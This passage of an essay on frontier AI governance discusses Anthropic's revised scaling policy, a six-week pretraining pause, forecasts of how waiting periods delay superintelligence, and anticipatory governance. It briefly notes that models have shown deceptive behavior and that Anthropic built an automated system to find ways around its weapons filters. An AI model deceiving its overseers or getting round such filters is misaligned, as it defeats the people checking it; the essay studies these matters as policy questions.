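Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, led the work on the new policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that Karnofsky now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic announced the change before it had to break the commitment, but thinks people had relied on its promises and will find it harder to trust the next ones. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then decided that honesty about what the company would do was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. Both points are fair, and either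 way, a government that had based its plans on the pause would have had to start again.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular risk reports and a list of safety goals that it describes as nonbinding. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters. This is progress, although the company set the goal and judged the result itself. It also kept changing the policy, putting three more versions into effect by the end of May.

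In the February version, a model reaches the threshold for speeding up AI research if it can compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one. The AI Futures Project inferred from METR's report that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, which would fit about 20 months of progress into a year. That is just short of the threshold, but METR's own range for the total acceleration, 1.3 to 3, extends well below and well above it. METR also compared Anthropic's pace with the company's own earlier pace, not with the field's in 2018–2024. The threshold is therefore ambiguous even though it is numerical. Even if a model clearly crossed it, that would mainly commit Anthropic to pursue its nonbinding goals.

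The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests asking what people would have promised in 2020. They might well have agreed to pause if AI showed deceptive behavior, and models have since shown it or come close, so the post argues that companies should pause now. The exercise is a useful check on thresholds that keep moving. But it is easy to choose triggers after the fact. Someone in 2020 might also have promised to relax if AI could pass the bar exam without causing a disaster.

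### A pause without a commitment

Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic delayed a model anyway. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said the next generation required better alignment and security than the company had at the time (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Amodei said he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

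This looks like an if-then decision, but without a threshold that outsiders could check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see training begin. The best evidence for the delay is that Anthropic had already mentioned it in its October filing to sell shares, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, but the filing doesn't show whether security or alignment improved.

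The six-week delay probably does little to postpone dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median postponement of two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because researchers can keep improving algorithms during the delay with the models they already have, and the next training run will benefit from those improvements.

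Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives the median delays if the wait applies throughout the period when AI takes over AI research:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
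| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

A short wait postpones superintelligence by more than the longer training delay does because the wait applies to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasters' model and finds that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait has a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain a year or two.

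These are medians from a model whose structure the forecasters have questioned, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Applying Lempert's method to the same simulations would be more useful, because it would show in which futures a 60-day wait gains too little time and what those futures have in common. One plausible common feature is that new models arrive so often that the previous one is always nearly as good.

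The estimate of two to three days also doesn't measure progress toward Anthropic's stated purpose for the delay, which was to improve security and alignment before training. Six weeks of work could make the model much harder to steal even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. An independent team could check this by testing the company's defenses against theft before and after the delay.

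### Anticipatory governance

Companies can withdraw their promises, and a trigger is useless if nobody can respond to it. The political scientist David Guston and his colleagues at Arizona State University focused on the ability to respond, mostly in their work on nanotechnology. Their approach, *anticipatory governance*, means building the capacity across society to manage a new technology while people still can. It is partly an answer to Collingridge's dilemma, and Guston firmly distinguishes it from prediction.

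Its three parts are foresight, engagement and integration. Engagement brings in members of the public before a technology is settled. Integration places social scientists and ethicists alongside researchers in the laboratory, where they can raise questions while the design is still easy to change. In 2008 Guston's center helped run a forum in which ordinary citizens at six sites across the United States studied technologies for human enhancement and wrote recommendations.

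The approach avoids having to choose a threshold, but it is hard to say how much capacity is enough or whether it would work under pressure. Foresight also often fails to lead to action. Azin and Zandhessami cite research that found few foresight exercises connect their findings to specific policy tools.

AI has versions of all three parts, though public engagement is probably the weakest. The UK and the OECD have published scenarios. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. These evaluators resemble Guston's embedded scholars, but their job is to check the company's work rather than help shape it, and their access currently depends on the company's permission.

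Governments had some measures in place by the end of 2026, many of which grew out of companies' voluntary policies. Under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, leading developers are expected to publish or maintain a framework for managing catastrophic risks. California also requires quarterly reports on those risks, according to Williams and Freund. The UK and the US have public bodies that test advanced models. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a White House accord on superintelligence encourages companies to admit embedded evaluators, and that the US has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

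Most of these measures collect information, and they would be useful under almost any timeline. But the laws largely let companies choose their own thresholds, which can still be vague. Amodei wants Congress to let the government block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees, but expects bitter disputes over individual models because the science of measuring risk is so poor.

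In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted their letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. People could sign without agreeing that a slowdown was needed yet, because the letter requested only the tools, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. These tools, such as ways to verify that every company and country is keeping an agreement, could take years to build. A government can check its own readiness much sooner. It can name the official who would receive a report that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and find out what that official could legally do that same day.
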